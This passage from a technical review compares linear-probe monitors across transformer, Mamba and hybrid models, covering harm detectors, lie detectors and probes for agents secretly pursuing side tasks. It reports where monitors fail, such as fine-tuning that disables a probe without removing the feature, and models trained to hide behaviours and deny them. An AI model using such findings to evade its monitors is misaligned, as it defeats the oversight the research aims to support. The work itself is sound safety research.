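| Transformer | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mamba | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
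| Mamba-2 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| LSTM | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| GRU | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

By the last layer, linear probes could read both quantities almost perfectly in all five architectures, as expected when a linear output layer has to read the answer. The architectures differed in how early the quantities became readable. In the transformer, depth was readable after one layer because the attention heads spread their weight fairly evenly over earlier tokens, which gives the feed-forward network the balance of openings and closings in a single step. The other architectures mostly needed a second layer.

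On parity, runs of the same architecture varied widely, which the averages don't show. At layer 3, the transformer's four runs ranged from 0.27 to 0.95. One GRU run scored 1.0 at the first layer, while the other three scored between 0.21 and 0.25. Random starting weights therefore mattered at least as much as the choice between some of these architectures. The permutation task gave similar results, with layer 3 scores of 0.46 for the transformer and 0.56 for Mamba.

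Nonlinear probes outperformed linear ones by less than one percentage point at the layers where each quantity became readable. The gap was about 6 points for depth at Mamba's first layer, so that layer held some of the information in a nonlinear form that the next layer made linear. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing from sequence position.

Jiang also changed individual components, but measured the effect on the models' answers rather than on probes. On parity sequences three times as long as those in training, the LSTM was 100% accurate, Mamba 77% and the transformer 67%. The transformer still lagged with two other ways of encoding position and with a gate added after attention, although the gated version also had a narrower feed-forward network. Removing Mamba's short convolution, which mixes each token with the three before it, lowered accuracy by 12.6 points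 on permutations and 6.8 on parity but had no significant effect on depth.

Changing the training target affected probe accuracy more than changing the architecture did. Jiang trained one group of models to report the type of the innermost open bracket and another to report only the depth, using the same sequences. Probes at layer 3 then predicted the bracket type, with chance at 50%. In transformers, their accuracy was 96% when the model was trained on type and 54% when it was trained on depth. In Mamba, the figures were 80% and 50%. Changing the target therefore shifted accuracy by 42 points in transformers and 30 in Mamba, while changing the architecture shifted it by at most 16. In small models, probes seem unable to read a feature that the training task does not require.

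Jiang then used these patterns to predict how readable three new tasks would be at different layers. None of the three predictions held for both the transformer and Mamba, so developers can't yet tell from a model's architecture the order in which its layers become readable.

In larger models, the architectures still differed in which layer was best to probe. In frozen copies of Pythia-1.4B, a transformer, and Mamba-1.4B, the best probes for depth were 73% and 76% accurate, with chance at 9%. But the best layer was the 3rd of 24 in Pythia and the 24th of 49 in Mamba. Smaller models fine-tuned to count brackets in Python code had the same pattern. Probes came within a percentage point of their best accuracy 55% of the way up Pythia-160M and 83% of the way up Mamba-130M. A developer who places a probe the same fraction of the way up a new architecture could easily choose a poor layer.

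The contrast between training targets disappeared at 1.4 billion parameters. When Jiang compared the Pythia and Mamba models at matched skill on the task, all the probes scored between 84% and 87%. An earlier result had seemed to show an effect of architecture, with a probe near chance in one Pythia run and at 81% in a Mamba run, but those two models had reached different levels of skill.

### Deleting a direction and fitting a new probe

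To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers often delete the probe's direction from the activation,

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

where ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. If the model's answers get worse, they conclude that it needed the feature. Jiang checked whether the deletion had removed the feature at all by fitting a new probe to the altered activations. Accuracy on depth in the transformer's first layer stayed at 1.000, and accuracy on parity in Mamba's last layer went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of the 60 combinations of task, architecture and training run, it stayed within 0.02 of the original.

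For example, suppose an activation stores the same bit y twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads only the first copy. Setting the first coordinate to zero leaves (0, y). The old probe then gives every text the same score, but a new probe can still read y perfectly from the second coordinate.

Jiang next deleted one direction at a time, refitting the probe after each deletion, until no linear probe beat chance or 100 of the 128 directions were gone. Reaching chance on parity took an average of 66 deletions in Mamba-2 and 72 in Mamba. In the LSTM, a new probe was still 86% accurate after 100 deletions. On parity and permutations, deleting all these directions removed 78–98% of the models' above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases, while deleting equally many random directions removed at most 4%.

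The tenth case was Mamba on parity, which lost 46% on average. In one run, 23 deletions left parity unreadable at the last layer, but the model still answered as well as before. If, as is usual, only a normalization and a linear output layer came after that point, the normalization must have made parity readable again, much as it did for truth in Ravfogel and colleagues' small transformer.

Because the model represents the feature redundantly, fine-tuning could disable a monitor's probe without removing the feature. Anyone who sees the probe's accuracy drop should therefore refit it before concluding that the model no longer represents the feature.

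Unless researchers correct for them, differences in how software returns activations could also be mistaken for differences between architectures. A standard implementation of Mamba returns the residual stream and the latest layer's output separately, so saving only the stream captures activations one layer too early. Jiang found that the saved vector differed from the correct one by 31% of its length in the middle of the network and by more than 90% at either end. For Pythia, the usual software returns the last activation after normalization and all the others before it.

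### A recurrent code that has to be read in order

Recurrent models do not always store information linearly. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. Small networks stored the symbols at every position along the same directions, using a different order of magnitude for each position.

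For example, this code can store x₁ and x₂, each +1 or −1, in the single number h = x₁ + x₂/2.

| x₁ | x₂ | h |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.5 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.5 |

A threshold at 0 reads x₁ from h, but no single threshold reads x₂, because its sign alternates as h falls. Once x₁ is known, subtracting it from h leaves x₂/2, which a threshold at 0 can read. The GRU decodes its state in much the same way. It outputs the first symbol, receives that symbol back as its next input, removes it from the state and can then read the second. Csordás and colleagues compare the code to an onion that the network peels layer by layer.

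Researchers tested how the network stored a sequence by editing its state to replace one stored symbol and checking whether the network then repeated the edited sequence. One kind of edit assumed that each position has its own directions, and the other assumed that each has its own magnitude.

| Width of the state | Success with separate directions | Success with separate magnitudes |
|---|---|---|
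| 48 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

A 64-dimensional state is too small to give each of 270 combinations of symbol and position its own direction without interference. Wide networks had enough room and learned linear codes. Networks of width 128 and 256 were also partly or mostly linear, since edits that assumed a separate direction for each pair of neighbouring symbols worked 54% and 97% of the time, respectively.

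At that width, neither linear nor ordinary nonlinear probes could recover the whole sequence from the state. Probes succeeded only if they also removed one symbol at a time. So a nonlinear probe's failure is weak evidence that information is absent.

The nonlinear storage depended on output feedback as well as width. When Csordás and colleagues trained equally small GRUs without feeding each output back in, the networks stored the symbols linearly. The output layer is linear in both cases, but with feedback it has to read only the next symbol at each step, so the later symbols can be stored nonlinearly.

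No one yet knows whether state-space language models use magnitude codes. Csordás and colleagues suspect they might, since any large model has many more features than dimensions. But magnitude codes suit lists that a network will read in order, so they may matter less for monitoring, which usually means detecting a general property such as harmful intent.

### Truth probes in models trained to answer falsely

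In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) made an early comparison of pretrained language models on a feature closer to safety. They used Mamba 2.8B and BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size trained on the same dataset. They fine-tuned 11 copies of each model, one per task, to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob".

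A useful monitor should find the correct answer even when the model gives a wrong one. Paulo and colleagues therefore trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob".

| Type of linear probe | Mamba, AUROC | Transformer, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
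| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 |

(The last method compares activations for the same question with two opposite answers. The paper's summary gives 0.52 for the transformer here, but the 11 results in its appendix average 0.71, and 0.52 is the result for the last task alone.)

The results give no reason to expect truth probes to work worse in Mamba, but the scores are too close to show that they work better. Most of Mamba's lead with difference-in-means probes comes from one set of science questions, where its AUROC was 0.91 and the other model's was 0.67. Without that task, the averages would be 0.77 and 0.76. Scores varied far more between tasks in both models, from about 0.98 for the sentiment of a review to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing, for squaring numbers.

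The transformer did slightly better on a related test. To tell "Bob" prompts from "Alice" prompts, Paulo and colleagues combined the probe scores from all layers and measured how unusual each combination was. With the difference in means, the AUROC was 0.85 for the transformer and 0.82 for Mamba.

They also trained a linear map at each layer to predict the model's next word. The predictions improved steadily with depth in transformers, Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent language model. At Mamba's early layers, the maps mostly returned the current word, because Mamba uses the same vectors to represent input words and to score output words. This design choice is unrelated to attention, but it affects comparisons of early layers.

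### Probing the state itself

All these probes read the residual stream, but the recurrent state is also worth probing because it holds everything the layer has retained from the text. Paulo and colleagues found that the states of Mamba and RWKV contain directions that affect behaviour. Adding the difference between two average states changed the models' answers.

In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) compared the final state of Mamba-130M with the average of its output vectors over all tokens. They froze the model and trained small nonlinear classifiers on each representation.

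| Task | Averaged outputs | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, accuracy | 84.4% | 79.0% |
| Grammatical acceptability, correlation with the correct labels | 0.253 | 0.000 |
| Whether two sentences are paraphrases, accuracy | 71.4% | 69.9% |

On grammar, the classifier trained on the final state labeled all 1,043 test sentences acceptable, including 322 that were not. Wagh and Singh think this happened because the states all point in almost the same direction, so the classifier receives nearly the same input every time. In a test with ten unrelated sentences, the average cosine similarity between states was 0.9999.

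A linear probe can separate nearly parallel vectors. For example, (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998, but a probe with weights (0, 1) separates them perfectly. The sentiment result also counts against the explanation, since a constant input could not produce 79% accuracy on a roughly balanced set of reviews. Two choices in the experiment may have contributed to the failure. Wagh and Singh averaged over one dimension of the state, reducing every 16 numbers to one. Their classifiers also rescaled each vector separately, which does not remove a large component that all the vectors share. A fairer test would subtract the average state, then fit a linear probe to all the numbers.

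Until someone compares probes on a layer's recurrent state with probes on its output, the output is the safer place for a probe. Mamba computes that output by applying a learned map, C_t, to its state, so the probe does not have to learn which combinations of state values are useful.

### Harm probes in five architectures

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tested probes for harmful requests in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a pure state-space model. They matched harmful and harmless prompts in length and wording, and a probe given only such surface features reached an AUROC of just 0.54. A linear probe on a layer's output, before it was added to the residual stream, reached 0.99. Probes reached 1.00 on the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B and on the layer output of Codestral-Mamba, which uses Mamba-2.

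Inside the Falcon-Mamba layer, probes reached 0.95 on the step size Δ_t but only 0.79 on B_t and 0.78 on C_t. Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that harm is concentrated in the step size. The gap could also arise because the probes on B_t and C_t had far fewer values to use. In the original Mamba design, B_t and C_t have only 16 values each, while the step size has a separate value for each of the layer's many channels.

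A probe trained on one architecture can also be carried over to another. Bosco and Srinivasan ran the same prompts through two models and looked for the rotation R that best aligned their activations x_i and y_i:

minimize Σᵢ |R x_i − y_i|², with RᵀR = I

If a rotation R aligns the first model's activations with the second's, a probe with weights w on the first model becomes a probe with weights Rw on the second. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so it can align the two sets of activations only if they already have similar shapes.

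Probes transferred from Llama reached an AUROC of 1.00 in both Falcon-Mamba and RWKV-6, while a control with shuffled categories reached 0.43 in RWKV-6. Near-perfect scores make it hard to compare models, so harder tests are more informative. When Bosco and Srinivasan left out one category of harm at a time, Falcon-Mamba's own probe scored 0.78 on the hardest category and the transferred probe scored 0.75. Using mismatched prompts to fit the rotation that transfers the probe reduced the score to 0.33.

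Transferring a direction from Llama to Falcon-Mamba could save a developer some labeling. When only a few Falcon-Mamba prompts were labeled, the direction from Llama caught 74.2% of harmful prompts, compared with 62.8% for a direction fitted to those labels alone, at a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless prompts. The Llama direction did better only on kinds of harm missing from those labels. A developer would still have to run both models on the same prompts to find the rotation between them, because copying the weights without it would not work.

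High AUROC again did not guarantee few false alarms. The Falcon-Mamba detector wrongly flagged 21% of the prompts in OR-Bench-hard, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

### Division of labour in hybrid models

Developers have practical reasons to combine attention with fixed-state layers. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), a hybrid with 8 billion parameters beat a comparable transformer on all 12 standard language tasks, by 2.65 points on average, and was expected to generate text faster. Released hybrids include Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H.

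Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, studied how attention layers and fixed-state layers work together to look up information. They listed eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", in each prompt and then asked for the value in one pair. Qwen3.5-9B has 32 layers, with one attention layer after every three fixed-state layers. When they cut the network off after a given layer and applied the unembedding, it did no better than guessing until they included layer 19 (counting from 0), an attention layer. Its advantage over guessing then jumped to 67% of the full model's. Performance on general knowledge, by contrast, improved gradually with depth.

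Layers 16 to 18, the fixed-state layers just before layer 19, determine what layer 19 looks up. When Zeng and colleagues copied these layers' output at the last token from a prompt about one word into a prompt about another, the model answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases. Copying only the layers' recurrent states worked equally often. The states therefore identify the requested item, and attention retrieves its content.

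This affects where to attach a probe. Suppose a prompt defines "mango" as the code name of a nerve agent and later asks how to make mango. At the last token, an activation below layer 19 may identify mango as the subject without including what it stands for. A fitted probe might find the meaning in an earlier layer than the cut-off test did, because that test relied on the unembedding. A developer should still test layers on both sides of the attention layers with prompts like this.

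The critical layers vary between models. Retrieval in the 7-billion-parameter Granite model depends on attention layers 25 and 35. In Qwen3.5-27B, several groups of fixed-state layers guide different attention layers, and no single group can redirect the answer. The models still represent the request in similar ways, even though Qwen uses a mechanism called Gated DeltaNet and Granite uses Mamba-2. After Zeng and colleagues fitted a linear map between Qwen3.5-9B and the Granite model, Qwen's output redirected Granite's answers in 99% of cases, and Granite's output redirected Qwen's in 83%.

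The position of attention layers may also affect linear probes, but no simple rule has held across the models tested. In small four-layer hybrids, Jiang found that readability at layer 3 averaged 0.9995 with one type of layer at the top and 0.6467 with the other. New training runs reproduced this result. In six-layer hybrids, the type of the top layer did not predict readability.

There is less evidence on safety probes in hybrids. Zamba2-7B combines Mamba-2 layers with shared attention blocks. Bosco and Srinivasan's harm probe from Llama reached an AUROC of 1.00 in this model, compared with 0.52 for the shuffled control. But the detectors fitted to Zamba2 also flagged harmless requests wrapped in jailbreak templates. Adding such requests to the training data fixed this for the detector on the attention output, but not for the one on the Mamba output. A developer therefore has to check for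 false alarms separately in each kind of layer in a hybrid.

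## Surveys of trained transformers: the depth at which features become readable

Linear probes can read some features near the input and others only in later layers, so anyone building a monitor has to choose which layer to probe. Much of the evidence for making that choice comes from surveys of released models. Researchers fit one probe per layer, plot its accuracy on new examples against depth, and compare the curves of different models. Because models have different numbers of layers, researchers often give depth as a fraction of the total. Layer 16 of 32 and layer 40 of 80 are both at 50% depth.

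Surveys cover far more models than controlled experiments, but they can't isolate the effect of architecture, because released models also differ in training data, size and fine-tuning. A pattern that many models share is better evidence than a difference between models, because it has held despite those other differences. If every model in the survey is a transformer, though, the pattern may not extend to other architectures.

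Reporting only each model's best layer can also create false differences between models, because those with more layers have more chances of a lucky score. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) avoids this by probing 12 layers in every model and choosing among them using data separate from the final test data. Reporting the layer with the best test score instead would have raised accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019.

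Probes on wider models have more weights, so they also need more training examples. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found almost no signal for one feature in Qwen 2.5 0.5B, whose activations have 896 dimensions, with fewer than about 400,000 training tokens, but a clear signal with more than about 540,000. Repeated runs on too little data agreed closely, so consistent results did not show that the probe had enough data.

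### Word forms in 25 models

The idea that features appear in a fixed order goes back to early probing of BERT, a 2018 language model from Google. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) reports that BERT represents the steps of traditional language analysis in identifiable regions of the network. This and similar studies led to a common view that early layers hold word forms, middle layers hold grammar and later layers hold meaning. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) questioned whether depth was the best explanation. They used a probe that also accounted for token positions, training rounds and random seeds, and found stronger regularities than the layer order.

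Li and Subramani (2026), in *Model Internal Sleuthing* (earlier titled *Echoes of BERT*), studied the same question in 25 transformers, from BERT to Qwen2.5-7B, and six languages. They probed for a word's lemma, or dictionary form, and its inflection. For "walked", the lemma is "walk" and the inflection is the past tense. Linear probes could read inflection throughout the models. Lemmas were easiest to read in early layers and became harder with depth.

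Li and Subramani also trained nonlinear probes. For lemmas, the linear probes were more accurate by 0.2 to 0.5, with the largest differences in early layers. A nonlinear probe can closely approximate any linear one, so a gap this large suggests that the nonlinear probes trained poorly or memorized their training examples. The comparison does not support Li and Subramani's conclusion that lemma information becomes increasingly nonlinear with depth, since the linear probes did better.

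Selectivity, measured with control labels of the kind Hewitt and Liang introduced, was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection in most languages but close to zero for lemmas. The lemma result is hard to interpret because lemmas are almost as arbitrary as the control's random tags, so a probe should do about equally well on both tasks however clearly the model represents words.

Large differences in the geometry of activations had little effect on how well linear probes read inflection. In the middle layer of Pythia-6.9B, a single direction accounted for at least 90% of the variation between activations, while in Llama 3.1 8B it took 2,051 directions to account for the same share. Probes could still read inflection in both models, because a dominant direction does not necessarily hinder a linear probe.

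Li and Subramani think these patterns are probably structural properties of transformers. In their results, inflection stayed readable across several transformer families, in models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters. But the survey included no state-space or recurrent models, so it can't separate the effects of the transformer design from those of learning to predict words. Training time also affected accuracy on lemmas, which peaked early and then slowly declined in checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia, while accuracy on inflection stayed high.

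### Sixteen kinds of prompt in four models

Whole prompts are closer to what a monitor has to classify. Bouwens, in *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, used 215 prompts in 16 categories and 128 probes to test whether the kind of task in a prompt could be read from four instruction-tuned models. The categories became readable in broadly the same order across the models, with some, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, readable earlier than others. The models differed more in their late layers, where, for example, probe accuracy dropped in Mistral-7B and Llama-8B showed a stronger concentration of confidence than the other models.

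The dataset is very small for this purpose. Each category has about 13 prompts, so holding out a fifth for testing gives only two or three test prompts per category, and one mistake changes a category's accuracy by a third or more. Bouwens calculates that the survey had an 80% chance of detecting agreement between two models' orderings only if their rank correlation was about 0.65 or higher.

The detailed ordering also depended on how Bouwens prepared the activations. By default, Bouwens shifted and rescaled each coordinate to a standard mean and spread. The resulting ordering had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the ordering from raw activations, and 0.10 with the ordering from activations scaled to length 1. A linear probe can make up for the default shift and rescaling by adjusting its weights, so raw activations are exactly as separable as standardized ones. The difference between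 these two orderings must therefore come from fitting probes with thousands of weights to so few prompts. For this reason, Bouwens draws conclusions only about early, middle and late phases, not about individual layers.

### Harmful prompts at every depth

Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, surveyed harmful intent with much more data. They took nine chat models from three families and seven collections of safe and unsafe prompts, read the activation of the last prompt token at every layer, and kept 30% of the prompts for testing. They compared a probe on the last layer with a probe on the best layer, which they chose using only training data. They also combined the probes from all layers:

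score = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + a_L s_L + b

Here sᵢ is the score of the logistic regression probe at layer i, and another logistic regression fits the weights a. Each score is a weighted sum of its layer's coordinates, so the total is still a linear probe, but over all the layers together.

| Model | Last layer, AUROC | Best single layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.921 | 0.926 | 0.945 |
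| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0.959 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.953 | 0.958 | 0.964 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.933 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.935 | 0.950 | 0.959 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.936 | 0.951 | 0.959 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.908 | 0.911 | 0.935 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.933 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.934 | 0.938 | 0.951 |

Using the best layer instead of the last raised AUROC by at most 0.005 in the Llama and Qwen models and by about 0.015 in the Gemma models. Combining all the layers added another 0.006 to 0.024. Larger models scored somewhat higher, but how much size helped varied by family. Going from 1 to 70 billion parameters raised the best-layer score by 0.032 in Llama, while going from 2 to 27 billion raised it by only 0.004 in Gemma. The smallest Gemma model matched Llama 3.1 8B.

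Small differences in AUROC corresponded to larger differences in detection rate at a practical threshold. When the probes flagged 3% of safe prompts, the best single layer caught 56% of unsafe ones on average, and the combination caught 64%.

Sim and Park also tested which properties of the score sequence identify a harmful prompt. Their Geometry-Lite probe scores each layer in three ways: by distance to the average safe and unsafe activations, by similarity to the nearest training examples, and by logistic regression. It then reduces each sequence to 13 numbers. Some describe the level of the scores, such as the final score and the share of layers on the unsafe side of the boundary. Others describe changes between neighbouring layers or the overall shape of the sequence.

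The numbers for level alone reached an AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.900 for changes and 0.851 for shape. All 39 numbers together reached 0.955. Harmful prompts therefore tend to stay on the unsafe side through many layers, and a monitor gains little from tracking how the score moves. However, Sim and Park count the total change from the first layer to the last as part of the level, so the level numbers include some information about change.

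### Testing on an unseen benchmark

In those tests, the training and test prompts came from the same seven collections, but a deployed monitor will receive prompts from other sources. Sim and Park therefore trained probes on six collections at a time and tested them on the seventh. The table gives the average AUROC over the nine models.

| Held-out collection | Best single layer | All layers, logistic regression | All layers, difference in means |
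|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.975 | 0.990 | 0.979 |
| DoNotAnswer | 0.880 | 0.933 | 0.868 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.870 | 0.900 | 0.906 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.835 | 0.965 | 0.920 |
| JBB-Behaviors | 0.832 | 0.871 | 0.937 |
| BeaverTails | 0.754 | 0.767 | 0.733 |
| ToxicChat | 0.751 | 0.799 | 0.877 |
| Mean | 0.842 | 0.889 | 0.889 |

The best single layer averaged 0.941 on familiar collections and about 0.10 less on prompts from a new source. That drop is three times the gain from moving from the smallest Llama model to the largest. Some of it may occur because the new test contains only one collection. On a mixture of collections, a probe can score well partly by recognizing which collection a prompt came from, if unsafe prompts are more common in some collections than in others.

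Combining layers helped more on unseen collections than on familiar ones. With logistic regression, it raised the average by 0.047 on unseen collections and by 0.013 on familiar ones. One possible reason is that the best layer for six collections is not always the best for the seventh, and a combined probe doesn't depend on choosing a single layer.

The difference in means was the weaker method on familiar collections, averaging 0.911 over all layers, but it lost only 0.022 on unseen ones. To find out why, Sim and Park measured the gap between the average scores of safe and unsafe prompts, divided by the spread within each class. When they held out one of the three collections they had marked in advance as hard (BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF), the gap for logistic regression shrank from 2.80 in training to 0.85 in testing, while the gap for the difference in means shrank from 1.06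 to 0.95. Logistic regression's gap may have shrunk more because prompts from a new source contain different interference from the kind it had learned to cancel.

Neither method would make a reliable monitor on the hard collections. At a threshold that flagged 5% of safe prompts, the best version of Geometry-Lite, which used only distances to the class averages, caught 37.5% of unsafe prompts.

### Lies and model size

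Deception is harder to survey because researchers have to establish that a model believes its answer is false. Detection rates also depend on the threshold they choose. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) reports AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 and a probe that caught 95–99% of deceptive responses when it flagged 1% of ordinary chat. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

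Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then used other prompts to make it answer honestly or lie. Two detectors were activation probes, a third used the probabilities of the model's answers to follow-up questions, and the fourth was a language model that read the tested model's reasoning.

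All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This does not establish that lies become more linearly readable as models grow, because detectors that never read activations also improved. More capable models may instead lie more consistently when prompted to. Capability also differs from size, as the study's capability index ranks Llama 3.3 70B below the reasoning version of Qwen 3.5 2B.

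The probes did much worse on lies that came from training. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models into 13 variants with hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations. The variants mention the behaviour in their reasoning but deny it when asked. Detectors were scored by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5. The detectors' median was 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies. On trained lies, the median was 0.52 for one probe and 0.65 for the other. The better probe still worked well when a prompt produced one of the same behaviours without fine-tuning. Since the architecture was the same in both cases, training alone can make a probe fail.

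*Telling FIBS* reports better results on seven of these variants and one new model with a hidden goal. Its probes read several layers and tokens together and were trained on a far larger dataset of about 163,000 transcripts. AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models and between 0.63 and 0.83 for the other three. These scores are not directly comparable with balanced accuracy, which depends on a threshold. The probe did about as well as a simpler method that compared the model's own probabilities of admitting and denying the goal, with a median AUROC of 0.908 against 0.913 for the simpler method.

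The same study tested whether probes could detect AI agents secretly working on a side task. In the Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 families, nearly every probe improved with model size, and all of them did far worse on the smallest model in each family. Before reading the activations, the researchers added a follow-up question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. Changing the wording of this question shifted a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more. A small model's poor score may therefore depend as much on how well it handles the question as on what its activations contain.

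On the largest model in the study, Kimi K3, an average of separate linear probes at different layers scored 0.89, while probes that read layers and tokens jointly scored 0.98. The joint probes were also nonlinear and read more tokens, so the difference cannot be attributed to combining layers alone. An average of separate nonlinear probes scored 0.94, so nonlinearity could account for about half of the difference. On most of the other larger models, all four kinds of probe scored within 0.05 of each other.

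Training probes on narrow data can make larger models look harder to probe. Kumar (2026) tested deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Probes that scored above 0.96 on clean tests failed when the data changed, and the problem appeared to grow with model size. But after Kumar added more varied writing styles to the probes' training data, detection was nearly perfect at both 4 and 27 billion parameters. Kumar also ruled out a mismatch between layers as the reason probes failed to transfer between subject areas.

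Other work also suggests that training data affects how well probes perform. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026), the choice of training prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance, leaving less than 30% for other factors, including the layer. EleutherAI, a research group, concluded after a lie-detection competition that probes work fairly well within a single scenario but can respond to signals unrelated to the conversation when used outside their training data.

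### A signal missing at every layer

For some features, a model may have no good layer to probe. Carmichael looked for signs that a prediction is worse than the model's confidence suggests. He took the model's loss on each token and subtracted the amount expected given the model's confidence and the activation's length. He then trained a linear probe to predict whether the remainder was positive.

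This control matters because a probe for errors can score well just by tracking the model's confidence. In the smallest GPT-2, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss fell from 0.514 to 0.289 after controlling for confidence and activation length. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence removed 60% of the correlation on average.

Carmichael's comparison within the Pythia family is closer to a controlled experiment than most surveys because the models share a training recipe. Three of the models, one with 410 million parameters and two with 1.4 billion parameters trained on different versions of the data, have 24 layers and 16 attention heads. At the end of training, their correlations were about 0.10, which is within the range of random probes. Six models with other configurations scored between 0.21 and 0.38.

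The signal was present early in training in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, but it faded while the model's predictions kept improving. It persisted in the 1-billion-parameter model, which has activations of the same width. A developer who tested a probe on an early checkpoint could therefore find a signal that the finished model lacks.

Carmichael concludes that configuration determines whether the signal persists. The evidence is suggestive, but it rests on three runs, and the numbers of layers and heads change together. Configuration also cannot be the only cause, because the signal differs between Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which both have 32 layers, 32 heads and 4,096 dimensions. The results concern prediction errors, so probes may still be able to read harmful intent or deception in models where this signal disappears.

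### Choosing a layer in a new model

The same layer number can fall at different relative depths in different models. Layer 20 is 63% of the way up Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, but 25% of the way up the 70B version, which has 80. Relative depth carries over better between models, though only as a range to search. *Telling FIBS* used six layers spread evenly from 30% to 90% of the depth in all nine of its models. Relative depth can still mislead when the architecture changes, as Jiang found with Pythia and Mamba.

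No single region is best for every feature, since lemmas are clearest in early layers while inflection is readable in almost every layer. For harmful intent in transformers, the choice of layer seems to matter little, because even the last layer came within about 0.015 of the best one in all of Sim and Park's models. But Bouwens's survey found a drop in Mistral-7B's late layers, which is a reason not to rely on the last layer alone.

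With differences this small, researchers can easily misidentify the best layer in a survey. A developer with a new transformer would do better to fit probes at several depths, then choose or combine them using prompts from a source not used for fitting. A final test needs prompts from a third source, because the second has already influenced the choice.

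## Observations of mixture-of-experts models

Most transformers in these surveys are dense, meaning every token passes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few experts, so a probe could also read the router's scores or a single expert's output. Splitting up the feed-forward network might also change what a probe can read in the residual stream.

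### How a router chooses experts

The router multiplies the token's normalized activation x by a matrix with one row of weights for each expert. This gives the experts scores s₁, s₂ and so on, which a softmax turns into positive weights that sum to 1:

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The layer then multiplies the output of each of the k highest-scoring experts by that expert's weight and adds the results to the residual stream. Suppose x is (2, 1), k is 2 and there are four experts.

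| Expert | Router's row | Score | Weight | Runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.24 | yes |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.09 | no |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.66 | yes |
| D | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.004 | no |

If A outputs (1, 0) and C outputs (0, 1), the layer adds (0.24, 0.66) to the stream. Some models rescale the chosen weights to sum to 1, which would make them 0.27 and 0.73 here.

### What a linear router implies

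A linear router scores expert A above expert B when (w_A − w_B)·x is positive, where x is the router's input and w_A and w_B are the experts' rows in its weight matrix. Each such comparison is a linear probe built into the model. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) note that the router is usually a linear map and conclude that only linearly accessible information can affect routing.

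This is true of each score, but the final choice combines several comparisons and can depend on something that no linear probe can read. Take the two-bit example again, with three experts whose scores are x₁ + x₂ + 1, −x₁ − x₂ + 1 and 0. (The router needs an added constant for this, or an activation with a constant coordinate.)

| x₁ | x₂ | Score of P | Score of Q | Score of R | Experts that run |
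|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 | −1 | 0 | P and R |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | P and Q |
| −1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | P and Q |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 0 | Q and R |

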